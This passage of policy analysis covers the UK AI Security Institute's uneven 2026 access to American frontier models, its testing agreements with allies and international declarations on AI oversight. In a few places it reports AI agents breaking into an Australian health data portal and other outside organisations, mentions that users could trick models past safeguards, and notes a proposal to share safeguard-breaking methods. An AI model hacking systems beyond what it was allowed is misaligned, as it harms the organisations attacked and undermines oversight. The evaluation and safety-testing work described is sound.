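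The timing was embarrassing for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. He had met President Trump in New York on 22 September while visiting the United Nations, and had used the visit to promote UK AISI as a leader in AI safety and regulation.

A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official justified the request by saying "Because they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. If it did, the policy probably existed before Politico reported it and may explain why UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. The British test of Astra could also fit the policy if American agencies had finished testing that model first.

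*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) states more firmly that the White House's instruction led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But the model came out three weeks before anyone reported the request, and neither the company nor the White House has said when officials made it. The American government had also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell how long an American review might take.

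The British government avoided criticising Washington. It replied that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, and that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. American developers could again give models to UK AISI before release without trouble from the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher adds that the change followed private lobbying by Narayan. The public does not know what Narayan offered, if anything.

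Narayan announced the next day that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list the others. The request that Politico reported was to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model does not by itself show that those two had resumed sharing. When a reporter asked about access, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

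No new restriction appears to have become public between then and the end of November. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an article of 17 November (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), treats access as restored but argues that UK AISI can no longer take it for granted.

### Which models UK AISI could test

UK AISI's access in 2026 varied by developer and by month. The table covers models for which there is public information about its access.

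| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, first version | Anthropic | April | Before release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | By May | After release |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June | Before release; further tests presumably needed a licence from 12 June |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June | After release |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | After release |
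| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September, to American organisations | Not before release; no confirmed test since |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | Before public release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | No confirmed test |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | No confirmed test |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Announced 30 September, with restricted access | Tests under way by 12 October; start date unknown |

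The entries for 22 September are the least certain. The companies released those models two days before Politico's report, and ITPro treated them as the ones affected. But UK AISI does not announce every test, so it may have seen one or more of them.

For a few weeks, UK AISI had more reliable access to Chinese models than to models from the United States, Britain's closest ally. Once Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, nobody in Beijing or Washington could easily stop UK AISI from testing it. However, the Chinese models were weaker, and UK AISI could not test them early enough to warn their developers before release.

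### Why the institute could not insist

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Dacombe (2026) calls this "a system of patronage" in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*. The agreements worked well for the joint tests of 2024, but the memorandum between the two governments did not guarantee that either institute would keep receiving unreleased models.

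The institute also needs American consent, which was easy to overlook while the US government did not object. The government can withdraw that consent through a legal order, as it did in June, or an informal request, as it did in September. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have been legally required to obey the September request, but refusing could still have harmed them, especially Anthropic. Less than three months before it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had switched off two products because of a government letter, one of which it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also wanted official approval to offer Mythos to more customers.

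UK AISI's good relations with a developer are therefore not enough to protect its access. American intelligence agencies might not be able to make up for the loss by sharing their own results. The NSA might tell GCHQ that a model was dangerous, but without access UK AISI could not check the claim or try attacks that American testers had missed.

Losing early access could have practical consequences. In the Lords debate, the minister said that after UK AISI tested Mythos and Fable, the government worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves. A government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* said that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that developers had changed models before release because of its findings.

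The harm from a delay depends on when the developer releases the model. Suppose American agencies spend three weeks testing a model and the developer releases it the next day. UK AISI starts testing that day and finds two weeks later that users can trick the model into helping them make a poison. Criminals have had those two weeks to find the same weakness. If the two countries had tested at the same time, the developer could have fixed the weakness before release. A delay would do much less harm if the developer also waited for the British results.

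### Security or protectionism

The American security argument is serious. A model that can find unknown flaws in common software may show its user how to break into American hospitals and power companies, and each additional organisation with access is another possible source of a leak. Australia provided a real example of the danger the day before Politico's report, when it disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA. A short American head start would be reasonable if it gave officials time to fix the software flaws that such models can find.

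Excluding UK AISI probably did little to prevent leaks. Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations, which together employ far more people than the British institute. The developers may be a greater risk. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that the developers' security could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

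The June episode also suggests that more testers make a model safer. Official and private teams had already tested Fable's safeguards at length, but Amazon's researchers still found a weakness that worried the US government. Another team of specialists might find the next such weakness before release. US CAISI is much smaller than UK AISI, so the United States has a lot to gain from British help.

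Securing American systems first can even put allies at risk, because British and American organisations use much of the same software. When a software company releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the original flaw and then look for organisations that have not installed it. British officials could prepare companies for this sooner if they had already tested the model.

The Financial Times reported that British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The European Commission had already complained in June, calling security a shared problem and saying that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika.

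"Protectionist" fairly describes the effect on companies. A British bank that cannot use Mythos 5.1 to find flaws in its systems is at a disadvantage to an American bank that can. The word fits the treatment of UK AISI less well, because the institute does not compete with American developers. The official's remark about "American companies" suggests that the White House thinks the United States is entitled to see its companies' models first, whether or not this helps American business. OpenAI's decision to share Astra and the quick reversal in October are also evidence against a settled plan to shut Britain out.

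### Legal powers and a British model

A peer in the June debate proposed giving UK AISI the power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in Britain. The minister did not accept the proposal and said existing regulators were best placed to deal with risks in their own sectors. The government also prefers to regulate most AI systems when people use them rather than when companies develop them.

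A law could require developers to submit a model to UK AISI before offering it in Britain. This would have helped with Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol if UK AISI did not see them in time. It would also let a developer answer an informal White House request by pointing to a legal duty. But it would not have given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer in Britain, and it could not override American export controls. A developer with conflicting instructions might delay its British release.

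Legal powers would therefore reduce the institute's dependence on companies more than its dependence on Washington, but they are still worth having. The changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Narayan planned to announce in October are much narrower. They would tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, but would not give UK AISI access to models.

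Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, wants Britain to train its own model. He told the Lords that the institute could lead the work for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A British model could give public services a fallback if they lost access to American ones, though at that price it would probably be far less capable than those models. It would do little for UK AISI, because testing it would not show whether the next version of Claude could attack a water company.

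Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that the government did not intend to spend a huge amount of public money on a frontier language model. His strategy has three steps:

- secure enough of the essential technology that Britain cannot make;
- buy it from several suppliers;
- build British products in selected fields, so that other countries depend on Britain too.

He was mostly discussing computer chips, for which this is sensible, but it is harder to apply to AI testing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are separate companies, so good relations with all three protect UK AISI if one refuses to share. But all three are American, so the White House could restrict them together. The last step is more promising, because UK AISI already makes tools and finds weaknesses that American developers value.

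### Work that needs no American permission

UK AISI could put more effort into open-weight models, which are useful to test because they are only a few months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If it lost access to the best closed models, it could still test open ones to see what criminals can do today, but it would have less warning of what they may be able to do later in the year.

Lord Tarassenko warned against relying on Chinese open models. This is reasonable advice for a hospital choosing software, but UK AISI could test a Chinese model without trusting it, by running it on an isolated computer and looking for hidden faults and dangerous abilities.

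Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose other work for UK AISI that does not depend on early access. The institute could help private British testing companies meet common standards and advise government departments on what to require from them. The national accreditation service could then certify the companies that qualified. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to study ways to verify claims about AI systems and trace what agents do. They put the British industry around AI testing at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. They also warn against stretching the institute's technical staff too thinly.

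These are good uses of UK AISI's expertise, and its testing platform, Inspect, gives it a head start. But testers who never see the strongest models may develop methods that fail on them, a risk that the Network's third exercise showed. The institute would do best to expand its independent work while continuing to seek early access.

### An agreement with Washington

A written agreement with the United States would address the September problem most directly. It could give American agencies a fixed period to test a model first, after which the developer could send it to UK AISI without further permission. The period could be 30 days, the limit President Trump's June order already sets for early government access. If a developer planned to release a model quickly, the two countries could test it at the same time.

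The agreement would need deadlines and named institutions. In August, the Five Eyes ministers promised timely access, but the White House still asked companies to hold models back from Britain the following month. The agreement should also say whether export controls apply to UK AISI, because a White House promise would help little if the Commerce Department could still demand a licence. A future administration might break even a detailed agreement, but companies would at least know what the two governments had agreed, and British officials could object before a model's release.

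## What Britain offers its Five Eyes partners and what it offers others

Britain relies on the United States for early access to AI models, and other governments look to Britain to learn what those models can do. In 2026 Britain signed or renewed agreements on AI testing with Australia, Canada and Norway. Only the Canadian announcement mentions Five Eyes channels, and none of the three guarantees a partner any test results.

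### Agreements with Australia, Canada and Norway

The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a memorandum with Australia in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share information on what advanced models can do, including how attackers and defenders could use them. They will also share research findings and develop good practice for evaluations, and may exchange staff. The announcement only summarises the memorandum, so the full text may also cover secret information. Australia needs a clause on secret information less than most countries do because its agencies already exchange secrets with British ones.

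On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) gives three priorities:

- security standards that work in both countries;
- better sharing of information, including "through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting";
- wider technical cooperation, with regular exchanges on models' capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods.

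The two governments promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. That is a cautious promise for a partnership more than two years old, especially since both institutes had already worked on the Network's hacking tests.

The announcement does not define "sensitive reporting". Intelligence agencies often use "reporting" for the assessments they send to other officials, so the phrase probably covers intelligence on subjects such as hackers who use a particular model. It could also cover unpublished test results. Five Eyes channels mainly connect intelligence agencies, so a report from GCHQ would normally go first to its Canadian counterpart, the Communications Security Establishment. Staff at the Canadian AI Safety Institute could read it only if they had the right clearance and needed it for their work.

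The third-party rule would also limit what the Canadian institute could do with the report. In July the institute proposed giving the Network's members methods for breaking a model's safeguards. If Britain sent such a method through a Five Eyes channel, Canada would need British consent before sending it to Singapore.

Norway belongs to neither Five Eyes nor the Network. Its agreement with Britain, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, dates from 12 November. Under it, UK AISI and the Norwegian body AI Norway would share good practice on security, testing and evaluation. They would share good practice on cyber security through Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Norway's National Security Authority. They would also exchange knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems.

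These terms resemble the Australian ones but are weaker, because the ministers committed only to "explore collaboration" in each area. The statement creates no legal obligations, and any cooperation depends on each country's laws, policies and resources. It is also broader than the Australian terms, because the ministers want to look for military AI systems that the two countries could develop and test together, and to cooperate on computing hardware.

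Britain's agreement with Singapore is older, so the comparison is imperfect. The two governments signed a memorandum of cooperation in London in November 2024, when the British institute still had "safety" in its name. They promised that their institutes would do research together and work towards shared policies, standards and guidance.

| Partner and date | Groups it shares with Britain | Main promises on AI testing | Possible later work | Route for sensitive information |
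|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, May 2026 | Five Eyes and the Network | Information on capabilities; research findings; good practice for evaluations | Staff exchanges | None in the announcement |
| Canada, October 2026 | Five Eyes and the Network | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods; compatible standards | Staff exchanges; coordinated evaluations | Five Eyes channels |
| Norway, November 2026 | Neither | None firm | Good practice; knowledge of capabilities and risks | The two cyber agencies, for good practice |
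| Singapore, November 2024 | The Network | Joint research; shared standards and guidance | None announced | None announced |

Canada has the firmest promises and Norway the weakest, but the practical difference between them may be small. Norway is a NATO member that has exchanged secrets with Britain for decades, so its security authority can probably receive British warnings securely. Singapore is in a worse position because neither Britain nor Singapore has announced a route for sending its institute anything sensitive, even though that institute has done more of the Network's testing than any other.

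None of the announcements includes a deadline for passing on a finding or a promise of results before a model's release. Britain could hardly promise results that early, because it needs the developer's consent and, as with Mythos 5.1, may not have the model.

### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

Cyber security officials from all five countries issued a joint warning about advanced AI on 22 June 2026. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) has six signatories:

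- Stephanie Crowe, Australian Cyber Security Centre;
- Rajiv Gupta, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security;
- Catriona Robinson, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre;
- Richard Horne, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre;
- Nick Andersen, the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency;
- David Imbordino, the NSA's cyber security directorate.

All except Andersen work for organisations that belong to their country's communications intelligence agency. No AI institute signed.

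The officials predicted that advanced models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They also claimed that AI helps less skilled attackers, makes attacks faster and more complex, and shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. They said adversaries were already using AI this way.

They gave no public evidence for any of this. The three-page statement contains no test scores, examples of attacks or names of models. Most of it advises company leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security fixes faster, deal with unsupported equipment, restrict access and rehearse for a breach. The officials acknowledged that these measures were not new. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) called the statement "light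 on details".

The advice does not need secret evidence, because a hospital should install security fixes quickly whether the danger arrives in three months or three years. But a hospital deciding whether to spend its budget on new computers or scanners has to know how urgent the threat is and how confident the agencies are, so the forecast needs support. The agencies could have cited public research without revealing a source. A month earlier, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had pointed to UK AISI's finding that models were rapidly getting better at complex cyber attacks.

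Later events made the warning more credible. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Those incidents are good evidence that models can carry out real attacks, but weaker evidence about what criminals can do, because criminals don't have a developer's computing power or its unreleased models.

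The officials' statement called their partnership "deep and transparent", but ten days earlier the US Commerce Department had required a licence for any foreigner to use Claude Mythos 5. Four of the five governments therefore presumably needed American permission to test one of the models that prompted the warning.

### Europe's attempts to test Mythos

In April 2026, before those controls, Britain offered to work on AI security with other "middle powers", countries that have influence but cannot match the United States or China. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada. According to ARY News, she promised that Britain would publish good practice on evaluations in July, and said the offer should not be seen as weakening ties with Washington. The Network completed its guidance that July, so other countries received the promised document.

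But European governments also wanted to test Mythos. UK AISI had tested the first version before its release in April. The Decoder reported that Germany's cyber security agency had only talked to Anthropic, and had learned something about how the model worked but could not try it. In May, Schaefer (2026) warned in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences against Mythos.

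In May, OpenAI gave the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. But Anthropic declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also quoted a Commission spokesman, who warned that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if it needed it.

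Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model at the end of May. ENISA was to join Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report.

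The EU also needed approval from the American government, which had at first opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments to preserve the country's technological lead. StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială* relays this account from a CNBC story that cites unnamed sources. The June export controls further complicated the talks.

By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, having waited more than three months after the offer and about five after Anthropic first presented Mythos. Anthropic had meanwhile released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, neither Anthropic nor the Commission had disclosed which configuration ENISA was using. The configuration matters because different safeguards can produce different results.

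It is unclear how much European law helped. The Commission credited "constructive engagement", and the AI Office's powers had taken effect only weeks earlier. The threat of using them may have encouraged Anthropic, but the end of the American controls is at least as good an explanation. The EU's AI Act applies to models placed on the European market, so it might not cover one offered only to American organisations.

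Britain could have shortened the wait by sending the EU its own results, if Anthropic had agreed. UK AISI published its finding that the first Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, but it is unclear whether British officials told their European counterparts more in private. Even a detailed British report would have been a poor substitute for the model, because ENISA could not have used a report to search for flaws in European systems.

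The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for access to advanced models. Techzine reported that the plan includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which they are developing with the Commission's research centre. The platform could make developers more willing to give European testers access to their models, though it would not remove the need for American consent.

### The call for control of frontier models

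Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led a broader attempt to change the terms of access. They launched a joint statement on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), first appeared with the names of 22 leaders, who represented 20 countries and the European Commission. They wanted

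- companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks;
- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation";
- UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help to verify compliance and convene states when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

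Five of the Network's ten members signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, the EU (through the Commission), Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France did not, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

Britain's absence is hard to explain by the content alone, since UK AISI already does the kind of testing the leaders want. The British government does not appear to have given a reason. The most likely one is that the United States opposes global governance of AI, and Andy Burnham met President Trump the day after the launch. But Burnham used his UN speech to commit Britain to leading work on a global agreement, as Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) noted, and Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In October the Cabinet Office even listed Canada's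 signature among recent steps to improve global AI security.

The leaders have limited power to get what they want. Their statement is not binding, and they did not specify the thresholds or create the institution. The companies that make the leading models are mostly American or Chinese, so most signatories cannot compel them to do anything. The EU has more influence because developers want to sell there.

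For a country like Kenya, "trusted evaluation" could also mean either a short report from an institute it trusts or the people and computers to test a model on its own. Receiving a report would be cheaper and could start sooner, but doing its own testing would let Kenya check the report's claim and ask questions that matter locally, such as whether a model's safeguards work in Kiswahili.

### The San Francisco Declaration

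Two months later, on 15 November, Britain did join an American-led agreement, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The other signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). All ten belong to Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs.

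The signatories want to protect "sensitive technology", which includes equipment, software and knowledge, and infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and computer networks. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Anews reported that they would set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, and "supply chain cooperation and security". It is unclear from this wording whether security has its own group or shares one with supply chains.

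The published aims do not include exchanging evaluations. The security work could still affect AI institutes, because attack tools and private test items might count as sensitive technology. If the signatories agreed on how to store such material, Singapore's institute could meet the standard and have a stronger case for receiving it. The standard could give officials another reason to refuse a country that had not signed.

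Canada, Britain's closest partner on paper, is outside Pax Silica. Bean wrote in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics had called the group's membership inconsistent for excluding Canada, though he considered the initiative well placed to coordinate technology policy. The European Union joined only in June 2026, after France initially objected, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the declaration a week after the first ten.

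The Network's members have therefore ended up in different combinations of groups.

| Network member | In Five Eyes | Signed the call for control at its launch | Signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| European Union | No | Yes | No, but expected to |
| France | No | No | No |
| Japan | No | No | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Yes | No |
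| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes | No | Yes |

Among the Network's members, only Australia and Singapore signed both documents at the start. This suggests that a government can support strict international testing and also join an American security group. Britain may have been more cautious than necessary, although it had more American access to lose than either of them.

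### How far knowledge spreads

A small group of allies can discuss a dangerous finding freely and then prepare a version safe to share more widely. There is some evidence that this works. UK AISI tested the first Mythos under restricted access and then published its main conclusion, which German officials could read even though they could not use the model. The Network's guidance and UK AISI's testing software are available to everyone. Norway's agreement suggests Britain is willing to discuss models' capabilities with a government outside both Five Eyes and the Network.

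For anything more detailed than a conclusion, the evidence on the other side is stronger. The Five Eyes agencies warned publicly that the danger was months away but published no measurements. ENISA received a model that its developer had already replaced. Britain met its July promise to the middle powers with advice on how to run tests, but France and Germany cannot learn from that advice what any particular model can do. The agreements with Australia, Canada and Norway have not yet led to any published joint results, though this deserves less weight because all three are recent and some exchanges may be private.

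Five Eyes countries probably learn more about attackers than other states do because they share intelligence, but they still need a developer's permission to test its model. In early June, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States known to have had access to Mythos, according to Mediafax. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had no known access, and neither did Germany, which is outside Five Eyes. States outside Five Eyes are therefore most disadvantaged on intelligence and least on methods, which are mostly public.

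More data would not help every government. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes middle powers as struggling to close a widening gap in AI capacity. A ministry without AI specialists could do little with 200 pages of test records, and a short warning and someone to call might help it more. Countries that have specialists but no secure laboratory could share one. For example, the EU could open its planned platform to testers from Norway if the developers agreed. Brookings argues that middle powers fall back on American-led groups when they have not built an alternative. A shared laboratory would be a practical way to start building one.

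The agreements could do more for outer states if they covered urgent warnings. If UK AISI found that an unreleased model could break into hospital booking software used in many countries, Britain could warn Canada through Five Eyes and Norway through the cyber agencies. But it has no announced route to Singapore or Kenya, whose hospitals may run the same software. The warning would only have to name the software so that hospitals could disconnect it until its maker had fixed it.

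Britain could arrange this country by country, but that would be slow and would help only its own partners. Linking all ten members of the Network this way would take 45 bilateral agreements. A single clause for the whole Network would be simpler. It could name a contact in each country, set a deadline of perhaps 48 hours, and list the few facts a warning should contain. Members would still need the consent of the developer or intelligence agency that supplied the information, so they should ask for it before testing begins.

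The United States was discussing something similar with China that autumn. Before the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. VOA reported that their planned mechanism for serious incidents was not yet operating. Britain and Singapore should find it easier to set up a warning system, because they already test models together and neither regards the other as a threat.
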